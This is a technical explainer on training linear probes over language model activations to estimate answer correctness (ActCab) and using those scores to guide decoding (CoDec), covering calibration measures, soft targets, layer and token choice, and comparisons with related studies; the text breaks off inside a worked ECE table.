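# Activation-based confidence calibration and guided decoding for language model factuality

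## What confidence, calibration and factuality mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. As it produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry some information about whether the answer is right. Activation-based confidence calibration trains a small classifier on these activations to output a probability that the answer is correct. Guided decoding uses that probability to influence which words come next as the model produces the answer. *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024) introduced ActCab, a confidence classifier, and CoDec, a decoding method that uses ActCab's scores.

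One test question repeats a myth by asking which subjects Einstein flunked in school. A model from Llama, Meta's family of openly downloadable models, answered that he flunked math and physics. This answer was as fluent as a true one, and at every step the model had output the word it gave the highest probability. When CoDec chose the words, the model answered that there is no evidence Einstein flunked anything.

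### How a model arrives at a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure picks one and appends it, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each, and retains the few whose tokens have the highest joint probability.

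The choice of decoding procedure matters because greedy decoding never revises a token once it is chosen. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that starts "Pluto is the". "Smallest" is a plausible next word because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences continue from there. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because Pluto is the second largest. Beam search can avoid some of these errors because it keeps several candidates, and one that begins "Pluto is the second" may turn out to be the most probable. But it still ranks candidates by probability, so when the false sentence is more probable overall, a better search only finds it more reliably.

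A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, which every layer of the model updates in turn. OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, the two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied, each have 32 layers and use 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. These vectors are the activations, or hidden states. Each layer also contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers can inspect the output of each head separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The chosen token's probability is a single number computed from thousands, so the vector may hold information about correctness that the probability leaves out.

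### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Factuality is whether a model's answers are true, and researchers measure it as accuracy on a question set. Calibration is how closely the confidence scores attached to those answers match the observed rate of success. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their scale. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

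A model can have any of these without the others. Suppose that it answers five questions and gets three right (1 marks a right answer, 0 a wrong one):

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Score A gives every answer the same confidence, 0.6, which is the model's average accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the answers are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE), the standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero. But it gives a user no reason to trust one answer more than another, and its AUROC is 0.5. Score B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but it averages 0.97 when only 60% of the answers are right. A user who took its values literally would be badly overconfident.

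Score B is easier to fix than score A, because no rescaling can produce a ranking from score A. Someone with a few labelled answers can stretch or shift score B's scale, or just move the cut-off to 0.96, without changing its ranking.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier behaved much like score B. They tested it on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, of which 48.6% were true. Using last-layer activations, it ranked the sentences fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but with the natural cut-off of 0.5 it labelled only 62% of them correctly. The classifiers labelled roughly 70% of the sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, 0.87, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

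This distinction matters for guided decoding. Liu and colleagues motivate CoDec with the intuition that a response with higher confidence is more likely to be correct if the model is well calibrated. Score A is well calibrated but doesn't favor any response over another. Adding the same 0.6 to the probability of every candidate word leaves the most probable word ranked first.

Good discrimination across a question set may still not be enough to guide decoding, which requires a score that separates candidate answers to the same question. Suppose a score is 0.9 for every possible answer to an easy question and 0.2 for every possible answer to a hard one. It could be well calibrated, and it would rank answers from different questions sensibly and help a user decide which ones to check. But it could not choose between answers to a single question, because it tracks only the question's difficulty.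 One example in the CoDec paper is the question of where the Pilgrims first landed, and this score would be the same for "Plymouth" as for the correct answer, "Provincetown".

### Where a confidence score can come from

The most obvious way to get a model's confidence is to prompt it for a probability between 0 and 1 that its answer is correct, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This requires the model to follow the instruction well, and small models have often done it badly. When Azaria and Mitchell prompted OPT-6.7b to judge whether statements were true, its accuracy was at most 52% without examples and 56% with them, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 reached 84.4% on the 245 sentences that OPT had generated, so the weakness depends partly on the model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models trained to be better assistants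 tend to be more overconfident than the base models they started from.

A second approach is to sample several answers to the same question and check how far they agree in meaning. A model with solid information should keep producing the same answer, while guesses should vary. The most obvious drawback is the extra computation. Liu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question for their version of this baseline. A more serious problem arises with questions like the Einstein one. If the training text repeats a myth often enough, most of the samples will repeat it too, so agreement will be high on a false answer.

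Token probabilities come free with every answer. To get a score for a whole answer of $n$ tokens, researchers commonly take the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$\left(p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n},$$

where the root keeps long answers from losing out merely because they multiply more numbers below 1. But these probabilities measure how expected the wording is, and truth is only one of the things that make wording expected. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 5 in 10 million, nearly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". Length explains much of this but apparently not all: taken as a geometric mean per word, the false sentence still comes out ahead, at roughly 0.027 against 0.018. Rare words drag a true sentence down, and a fact that has many correct phrasings spreads its probability over all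 of them, so that a single false phrasing can beat each one.

The fourth source is the activations. On those two sentences, the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained gave 0.03 to the one saying the Earth is flat and 0.62 to the one saying it is round. Such a classifier adds very little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. But it needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models that a company offers only through an interface, and it usually needs answers labeled right or wrong. It may also work better on some kinds of text than others. The same classifier gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which Azaria and Mitchell label as true and which contains a very rare word. So unusual wording affects activation-based scores too, though it seems to affect them less. And as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it is still hard to explain why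 a given answer gets a high score.

### Early evidence that activations separate true from false

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked for truth in a model's activations without using any labels. The method turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering "Yes" and one "No", and searches the activations for a direction along which the two statements' probabilities of being true add up to 1 without both being 0.5. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, its accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the activation-based method was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. The method does not determine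 which end of the direction means "true", and the reported accuracies assume the better of the two labellings. A simple linear classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%, which supports using labels where they exist.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network on a language model's activations for true and false statements from five topics, such as cities and inventions, and tested it on a sixth so that it could not rely on memorizing the subject matter. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. On sentences that OPT had generated itself, performance was clearly worse (the 62% above), and the best layer changed. This matters for scoring a model's own answers, which are seldom as simple as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba".

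Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, studied classifiers on single attention heads. Their summary of the work reports that classifiers on the best heads distinguished true answers from false ones with more than 83% accuracy, on a set of questions where the model's generated answers were right only 30% of the time. The two figures measure different tasks, and a classifier choosing between two labels gets far more right by luck than a model that has to write a whole sentence.

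Later work has extended these results and disputed what they mean. Du and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that the direction separating true from false statements barely changed. But Cheang, Chan, Zhang and Deng claim in the title of a 2026 paper, cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If they are right, a classifier may detect that the model has retrieved something familiar, which is often true but can also be a popular myth.

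### Reading the signal or changing it

There are two ways to use such a signal. The first is to leave the model's computation unchanged and use the score to choose which candidate word to write, which of several finished answers to keep, or whether to answer at all. CoDec takes this approach. The second is to edit the activations during generation, pushing them along the direction that seems to correspond to truth so that the model produces different words. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) does this at selected attention heads, and Representation Engineering (RepE) does it across layers.

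Liu and colleagues argue that reading a model's activations is safer than editing them, because editing interferes with the computation that produces the answer and can make it worse. But reading can only help choose among the candidate words, so even a perfect score won't lead to a correct answer if none of the candidates does.

### What the benchmarks ask

Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on five sets of questions, which the model has to answer in its own words and without looking anything up.

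| Question set | What it asks | Typical answer | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Factual queries that people typed into Google's search engine | A phrase | 1,000 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions written by trivia enthusiasts | A phrase | 1,000 |
| SciQ | School-level science, such as the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust | A phrase | 1,000 |
| WikiQA | Queries from Bing's search logs that a sentence in Wikipedia answers | A sentence | 293 |
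| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | A sentence | 420 |

The first four mostly test whether the model has learned the fact at all, so accuracy is the natural measure. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) instead uses 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. It targets "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are likely given the text a model was trained on. As in the Einstein question, the most probable answer can differ from the true one. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

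Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. For some questions a refusal is the right response. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used includes a question about the square root of banana, with "I have no comment" as the answer. So that a model can't score well by refusing every question, evaluators also measure informativeness, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of questions that the model answers. True\*Info is the truthfulness score multiplied by the informativeness score.

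Take ten questions, with four correct answers, two refusals and four false answers. Six of the ten are truthful and eight are informative, so True\*Info is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Yet only 40% of the answers are both true and informative. The difference follows from the definition. Write $J$ for the share of answers that are both, $R$ for refusals and $F$ for false answers, and assume that only refusals are uninformative. Since the three shares add up to 1,

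$$\text{True*Info} = (J+R)(J+F) = J + R \cdot F.$$

The extra term can be large. Lin and colleagues reported that 21% of their best model's answers were both true and informative, whereas multiplying its truthful share (58%) by its informative share (63%) gives about 37%. Liu and colleagues report the product, so their figures are not comparable with that 21%. Under the formula, a method can also raise True\*Info without producing any more correct answers, by turning false answers into refusals, as long as false answers remain more common than refusals.

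## Training a confidence probe on the model's own answers

Liu and colleagues trained ActCab, a confidence probe for Llama 2 7B, on the model's own answers. They sampled answers, labelled each one right or wrong, and fitted a single linear layer to the model's activations, using softened labels in place of 0 and 1. Probes often do worse on kinds of questions they were not trained on, and the researchers avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each of their five question sets. Training took less than an hour per set on one graphics card.

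### Step 1: sample answers from the model

Liu and colleagues sampled four answers from the model for each training question. The prompt started with 15 solved examples from the training set so that a model without assistant training would still answer in the expected format. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ each supplied 2,000 training questions, WikiQA supplied 1,040, and TruthfulQA supplied 397. Holding out 20% of these for choosing settings left about 6,400 answers for each of the three larger sets, 3,300 for WikiQA and 1,270 for TruthfulQA.

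Liu and colleagues argue that the training answers should come from the same distribution as the answers the probe will later score, so they advise against using the true and false human-written answers that come with TruthfulQA, even though that would be less work. Activations depend on wording as well as content, and people use phrasings that the model would rarely generate. People's mistakes also differ from the model's. A false answer written for a benchmark may be one the model is very unlikely to generate, whereas the probe has to catch mistakes that the model is fairly likely to generate. Azaria and Mitchell's results fit this argument, since their classifier was clearly less accurate on sentences that OPT had generated than on prepared statements.

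The probe's scores also depend on the proportion of right answers in its training set. Written sets usually pair one true answer with one false one, so half the answers are right. If the model itself is right 90% of the time, the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. Even if right and wrong answers look exactly as they did in training, every score's odds then need multiplying by 9. An answer that scores 0.5 is 90% likely to be right, and one that scores 0.2 is about 69% likely. Training on answers sampled from the model gives the right proportion, as long as the later questions are about as hard as the training questions.

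Drawing several answers per question has a further benefit that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. When the model gets a question both right and wrong, the probe can't use the question's difficulty to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If each sample is right with probability $p$, four samples include both kinds with probability $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$. This is about 88% for $p = 0.5$ but only 34% for $p = 0.9$ or $p = 0.1$. Questions of medium difficulty therefore supply most of the contrast that guided decoding needs, and a training set of very easy and very hard questions would supply little.

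Liu and colleagues changed this procedure when they compared CoDec with activation editing. RepE needs a right and a wrong answer to every question, so they used the benchmark's reference answers as the right ones and sampled the wrong ones from the model. The right and wrong answers therefore differ in source as well as in truth. A probe could do well partly by detecting the model's phrasing, and it would then give low scores to much of what the model writes, whether or not it is true.

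### Step 2: label each answer

There were thousands of sampled answers, so Liu and colleagues had to grade them automatically. For the three datasets with short answers, they compared each answer with the reference using ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores, and counted anything above 0.3 as correct. Word overlap works badly for whole sentences, so for TruthfulQA and WikiQA they asked GPT-4 whether the model's answer and the reference had the same meaning.

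Both rules make mistakes. The common version of ROUGE balances the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. One SciQ question asks for the term for the total kinetic energy of moving particles of matter. The reference is "thermal energy", and greedy decoding produced "kinetic energy". Half the words match in each direction, so the score is 0.5 and the rule would count this wrong answer as right. The rule can also count a right answer as wrong, as it would for the six-word answer "The Pilgrims first landed in Provincetown", which scores 2/7, or 0.29, against the one-word reference "Provincetown". The solved examples in the prompt keep most answers shorter than that, but the rule still penalises length, and a probe may learn this.

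GPT-4 can recognise paraphrases, but it is prompted to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, and a true answer may not be. For example, "nothing in particular" and "gas bubbles in the joint fluid pop" are both defensible answers to the question of what happens when you crack your knuckles, but a strict reader would say they differ in meaning.

How much damage this does depends on whether the errors are random. Let $\alpha$ be the share of right answers that the labeller marks wrong and $\beta$ the share of wrong answers that it marks right. An answer that is truly right with probability $p$ then gets the label "right" with probability

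$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \beta\,(1-p).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The probe learns these compressed values. It still ranks answers in the same order, because the formula increases with $p$, but its confidence is too low when the true probability is high and too high when it is low. If the same rule labels the test answers, the usual calibration measures won't reveal the problem, because the probe's confidence matches those labels. Systematic errors are worse because they can also change the ranking. For example, if the labeller tends to reject long answers, the probe can learn to give long answers low scores.

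Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labels from ROUGE or GPT-4 might be noisy, and suggest this as one reason the editing methods did worse in their experiments than in the original papers. They don't report how often the labels are wrong. Checking a few hundred by hand would give a rough estimate of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and would be well worth doing before anyone treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

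### Step 3: fit one linear layer

The model computes a vector $h_i$ for each of the $n$ tokens in an answer. ActCab takes these vectors from the last layer and averages them. It then multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(W \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

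Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $W$ the weights and $b$ the constant. For Llama 2 7B, the probe has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and the constant), roughly 0.00006% as many as the language model has.

Because everything before the sigmoid $\sigma$ is linear, scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the tokens' individual scores. CoDec can therefore apply the same weights to a single token. But averaging can hide a mistake confined to one token. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer score 2 each and the tenth, a false word, scores −8. The average is 1, which gives a confidence of 0.73, compared with 0.88 if all ten tokens scored 2. Tokens after the mistake may carry some trace of it because they can attend to it, but earlier tokens cannot.

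Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the probe's output and the label. Liu and colleagues prefer this to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because they expect regression to produce smoother scores. The argument isn't very convincing, since both losses are lowest, on average, when the output equals the true probability. Cross-entropy also has a small advantage. If a probe with a constant term is fully fitted with cross-entropy, its average score on the training set equals the share of right answers there. Squared error passed through a sigmoid doesn't guarantee this. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tried both losses when training linear probes and chose cross-entropy for all three models.

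### Step 4: replace the labels with soft targets

A probe trained on labels of 0 and 1 works without the last step. That step is meant to improve the probe's calibration by giving each answer a target that reflects how often similar answers are right.

Liu and colleagues split the training answers into K parts and score each part with a probe trained on the others. They sort the answers into ten bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on) and use the share of correct answers in each bin as the target for every answer in that bin. Then they train the final probe on these targets.

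If 200 answers have held-out scores between 0.8 and 0.9 but only 130 of them (65%) are right, the scores are too high. All 200 answers then get the target 0.65, which replaces the original labels of 1 for the 130 right answers and 0 for the 70 wrong ones. Label smoothing, an older method, instead moves every label the same distance away from 0 or 1, regardless of how hard the question is.

The targets are less precise when bins contain fewer answers. For an accuracy of 0.65, the standard error is about 0.03 with 200 answers in a bin and 0.15 with ten. If answers to the same question fall into different parts of the data split, the probe is tested on a question it has trained on, so it will seem to perform better than it would on a new question. Keeping all four answers to a question together avoids this. Liu and colleagues describe a split of the training instances but don't say whether they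 kept each question's answers together.

Soft targets also discard some of the information in the original labels. If a right and a wrong answer to the same question fall in the same bin, they get the same target, although the original labels would have trained the probe to score them differently. The final probe is fitted to the corrected outputs of the earlier probes, which add no new information about which of the 200 answers were right.

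### Are 0/1 labels really the problem?

Liu and colleagues say that the original labels encourage extreme outputs and so lead to over- or underconfidence. This can't be the full explanation. Consider answers whose activations look alike, of which a share $p$ is right. If the probe gives them all the score $q$, and $Y$ is the 0/1 label, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-q)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

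The second term doesn't depend on the probe, so the error is lowest when $q = p$. Labels of 0 and 1 already reward the true probability. In the example with 200 answers, the total squared error on the original labels for a shared score $q$ is

$$130(1-q)^2 + 70q^2 = 200(q-0.65)^2 + 45.5,$$

and on the soft targets it is the same expression without the 45.5. Both are lowest at exactly 0.65. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the chance that a model answers a given question correctly when one samples from it repeatedly: the expected error on single answers equals the error against that chance plus a variance that no confidence score can reduce.

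So if soft targets help, the reason has to be that there are too few answers, or that the probe doesn't fit them well enough to reach the minimum. The evidence that they help comes from a version of ActCab that Liu and colleagues trained on 0/1 labels:

| Question set | Answers used for training (approx.) | ECE with 0/1 labels | ECE with soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6,400 | 0.072 | 0.056 |
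| SciQ | 6,400 | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| TriviaQA | 6,400 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| WikiQA | 3,300 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,270 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

The average ECE falls by about a third, from 0.080 to 0.054. Liu and colleagues give 48%, which is the difference divided by the smaller number. The Brier score, which also depends on how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, improves by only 3%.

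Too little data seems the more likely reason. TruthfulQA has fewer answers than the probe has weights, so a linear classifier can usually fit every training label, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1 and makes it overconfident on new answers. This overconfidence shows up in held-out scores, and the bin accuracies correct it. Consistent with this, soft targets help most on TruthfulQA. But they hardly help on WikiQA, which also has fewer answers than the probe has weights, so the amount of data can't explain everything. Some of the variation may be noise, since there are only 293 test questions for WikiQA and 420 for TruthfulQA.

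Undertraining may also contribute to miscalibrated scores, which would have little to do with the labels. ActCab trains the probe for 100 passes through the data with a small step size, which comes to about 1,000 updates for TruthfulQA. Training with squared error through a sigmoid also corrects scores close to 0 or 1 slowly, even when they are badly wrong.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also supports the data explanation. Kale trained linear probes on 0/1 labels for five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For probes that read the activations after the answer, increasing the training set from 25 to 500 examples lowered the ECE, averaged over the models, from 0.245 to 0.167, with no change in the type of label.

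Kale also tested another kind of soft target, the scores of a "teacher" probe that reads the activations after the model has answered. These scores serve as the targets for a second probe, which reads only the activations from before the answer. With 500 examples, the second probe's ECE averaged 0.186, against 0.225 for a pre-answer probe trained on 0/1 labels. With 25 examples, the figures were 0.265 and 0.303. The 25-example comparison gives soft targets an unfair advantage, because the teacher had trained on the full set of labels while the competing probe had only 25.

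The type of probe also matters. Kale used ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, for the soft targets and logistic regression for the 0/1 labels. With logistic regression for both, the soft targets did no better on factual questions (0.183 against 0.156 for the 0/1 labels) and about the same on logic (0.228 against 0.231). Soft targets can therefore help when there is little data, but a good part of the gain depends on the type of probe fitted to them.

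Liu and colleagues don't compare step 4 with a simpler alternative, which is to train the probe on 0/1 labels and then correct its scores, replacing any score between 0.8 and 0.9 with 0.65. Both methods use the same held-out scores and bins. ActCab's method has the practical advantage of producing a single smooth function, which can also score single tokens, but whether it is better calibrated is an open question.

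### Which layer to read

ActCab uses the last layer. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that this is a poor choice because by then the model has condensed its activations into a prediction of the next word and may have lost some of the information about truth.

Kale's results mostly agree. He trained separate probes at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32, and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the results on factual questions after the answer were:

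| Layer | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The last layer has twice the ECE of layer 16 and is clearly worse at ranking the answers. Across models and subjects, calibration was usually best between layers 16 and 24. But the larger models have more than 32 layers (Qwen3-32B has 64), so layer 32 is near or a little past their middle, and the comparison doesn't show how well their last layer would perform.

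Choosing a layer by ECE alone, as Kale did, is also risky. For Qwen3-14B on the same questions, layer 8 had a slightly lower ECE than layer 16 (0.08 against 0.09) but a much lower AUROC (0.69 against 0.79). Layer 16 is therefore better for choosing between answers. The validation set used to choose the layer had only about 108 examples, spread over ten bins, so small differences in ECE mean very little.

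Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on a small graphics card. On three public benchmarks, linear probes ranked answers best between layers 13 and 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and around layer 19 or 20 of 28 in Qwen, about two-thirds of the way up. The exact choice wasn't critical, since using a single fixed layer for each model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with the best layer for each benchmark. The middle layers are therefore a reasonable starting point, though the best layer may be somewhat higher, as in Qwen.

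### Whole layers or selected attention heads

Chen and colleagues took their activations from individual attention heads. They first trained a small classifier on each head's output to measure how well that head alone separated true from false. Then they kept the best heads, as many as a single layer contains, joined their outputs into one vector and trained a linear probe on it, using ActCab's soft targets. In LLaMA2-13B-Chat, a layer has 40 heads with 128 numbers each, so the vector has 5,120 numbers, the same number as the last layer. The gain therefore can't come from giving the probe more inputs.

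They tested the probe on whether final answers were right:

| Test set | Measure | Selected heads (Chen and colleagues) | ActCab | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | ECE | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.271 |
| | Brier | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.302 |
| | AUROC | 0.934 | 0.868 | 0.678 |
| TruthfulQA | ECE | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.284 |
| | Brier | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.344 |
| | AUROC | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.480 |
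| SciQ | ECE | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.223 |
| | Brier | 0.095 | 0.132 | 0.183 |
| | AUROC | 0.937 | 0.897 | 0.949 |
| CommonsenseQA | ECE | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.167 |
| | Brier | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.184 |
| | AUROC | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.873 |

The selected heads beat ActCab on every measure, by a wide margin on WikiQA and very little on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Sequence likelihood, the average token probability, needs no training, yet on SciQ it ranks the answers better than either probe (0.949 against 0.937 and 0.897), although Chen and colleagues say that their method consistently outperformed its competitors. Its ECE there is poor because its scores are on the wrong scale, which a few labelled answers could largely correct. On TruthfulQA, where the false answers are popular ones, likelihood does slightly worse than chance, and a trained probe helps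 far more than it does on the other datasets.

The comparison doesn't show that middle layers caused the gain. Chen and colleagues changed the depth, switched from whole layers to heads, and read only the last token, whereas ActCab averages over the whole answer. Any of these changes could account for the improvement. A probe on the last token of a single middle layer would have helped separate their effects.

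Chen and colleagues developed the probe to judge steps in a chain of reasoning and use its judgments to guide a search. Using a single head, the probe could distinguish true from false next steps with up to 85% accuracy, and the best heads were again mostly in the middle layers. The pattern was similar in LLaVA, a model built on Llama that also takes images, so they suggest that the signal arises in pre-training.

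### Which token to read

The last token is a reasonable choice because attention gives it access to the whole answer, while the first token's activations are computed before the model has written the rest. But the last token may be a full stop or another token with little to do with the content, and averaging over all the tokens is less sensitive to how the answer ends. The two methods are the same for a one-token answer, so if averaging were ActCab's main weakness, the selected heads should gain most on sentence-length answers. Their largest AUROC gain is indeed on WikiQA, but the second largest is on SciQ, where answers are phrases, so the pattern is unclear.

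"Mean pooling" can refer to averaging over tokens or over layers. Yang and colleagues report that mean pooling worked best on their validation sets, but they averaged the activations of the question's last token across all layers, which for Qwen3-8B means 37 vectors. This average beat any single layer and removes the need to search for the best one. It is not evidence for ActCab's method of averaging over the tokens of an answer.

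### Before or after the answer

Yang and colleagues' probe predicts, before the model writes anything, how often the model would answer a question correctly. They train it on the share of correct answers among 100 samples per question, but ten samples worked almost as well. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Brier score of the probe for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.0364 with 100 samples to 0.0370 with ten. On TriviaQA, the probes for two of the three models did slightly better with ten. With more than 7,000 training questions, noise in the individual targets mostly averages out, as expected from the argument about 0/1 labels.

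A score like this takes less compute than generating a single token, and it is useful for deciding whether to look something up or which questions should get more compute. But it reflects only the question's difficulty, so it can't help choose between answers.

Waiting until the answer is complete also makes the score more accurate. Kale trained probes on the last token of a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, placed either before or after the answer. Moving the prompt after the answer raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.756 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.722 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.668 on mathematics. The later probe needs about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation, because the model has to write the answer first. With the teacher's scores as targets, the early probe reached 0.731 on factual questions, which closed more than half of the gap. If a system is going to produce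 the answer anyway, it avoids most of the extra computation and has little reason to use the early probe.

### Linear or non-linear probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one intermediate layer, can also detect nonlinear combinations of them. This extra ability gave almost no benefit in the 2026 comparisons. Yang and colleagues found no difference between two-layer MLPs and linear probes. Aiersilan found that the AUROC of the two differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

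Kale found MLPs to be much worse, but he measured calibration. With 600 training examples, the ECE of probes that read the activations after the answer was:

| Probe | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| MLP, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| MLP, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

Kale balanced his data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. A probe that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would therefore have an ECE of at most 0.15. The MLPs do far worse than that, most likely because they fit the training answers almost perfectly and are then overconfident on new ones. Even logistic regression exceeds 0.15 on mathematics. This is compatible with Aiersilan's result, which concerns only ranking. With a few hundred or a few thousand labelled answers, a linear probe is a safer choice than an MLP.

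### Why some reported scores are so high

Aiersilan's linear probes reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000, while Kale's, also on models of modest size, averaged 0.756 on factual questions. Most of the gap probably comes from how the probes were tested. Kale's probes judged the models' own answers, whereas Aiersilan fed the model true and false answers from the benchmarks, in roughly equal numbers. The easiest set consists of statements such as "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris" or "Berlin", and a model of this size would hardly ever write "Berlin" there. A probe can get such a pair right just by detecting that the word is unexpected.

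The highest scores on a public benchmark, at least 0.997, came from HaluEval, which supplies a passage with the relevant facts. GPT-style models wrote its false answers, so style may give them away. A much cruder signal, the spread of the last token's attention in the first layer, averaged over the heads, also gave an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on this set. Aiersilan explains this by attention concentrating on the relevant part of the passage when it supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, so it seems at least as likely that a surface feature, such as the answer's length or its overlap with the passage, separates many of the pairs.

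Aiersilan acknowledges how much the set-up favours probes. The methods that sample several answers and check their agreement do not use the supplied answer, so their scores near 0.5 are weak evidence of how they would do in normal use. Aiersilan also notes that results may differ for freely generated answers. Each dataset had only 400 items, a fifth of them for testing, and the reported figure is for the best layer, which favours the probes a little more. The location of the best layers may well carry over to a model's own answers, since Kale found a similar range there, but an AUROC of 0.9 or more is much less likely to.

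## Checking whether the confidence can be trusted

Researchers mostly check confidence scores with ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose that a probe scores ten answers, six of which are right:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
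| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ECE sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score, $\text{conf}(b)$, with its share of right answers, $\text{acc}(b)$. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ that it holds out of all $N$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

With five bins, the ten answers give:

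| Bin | Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
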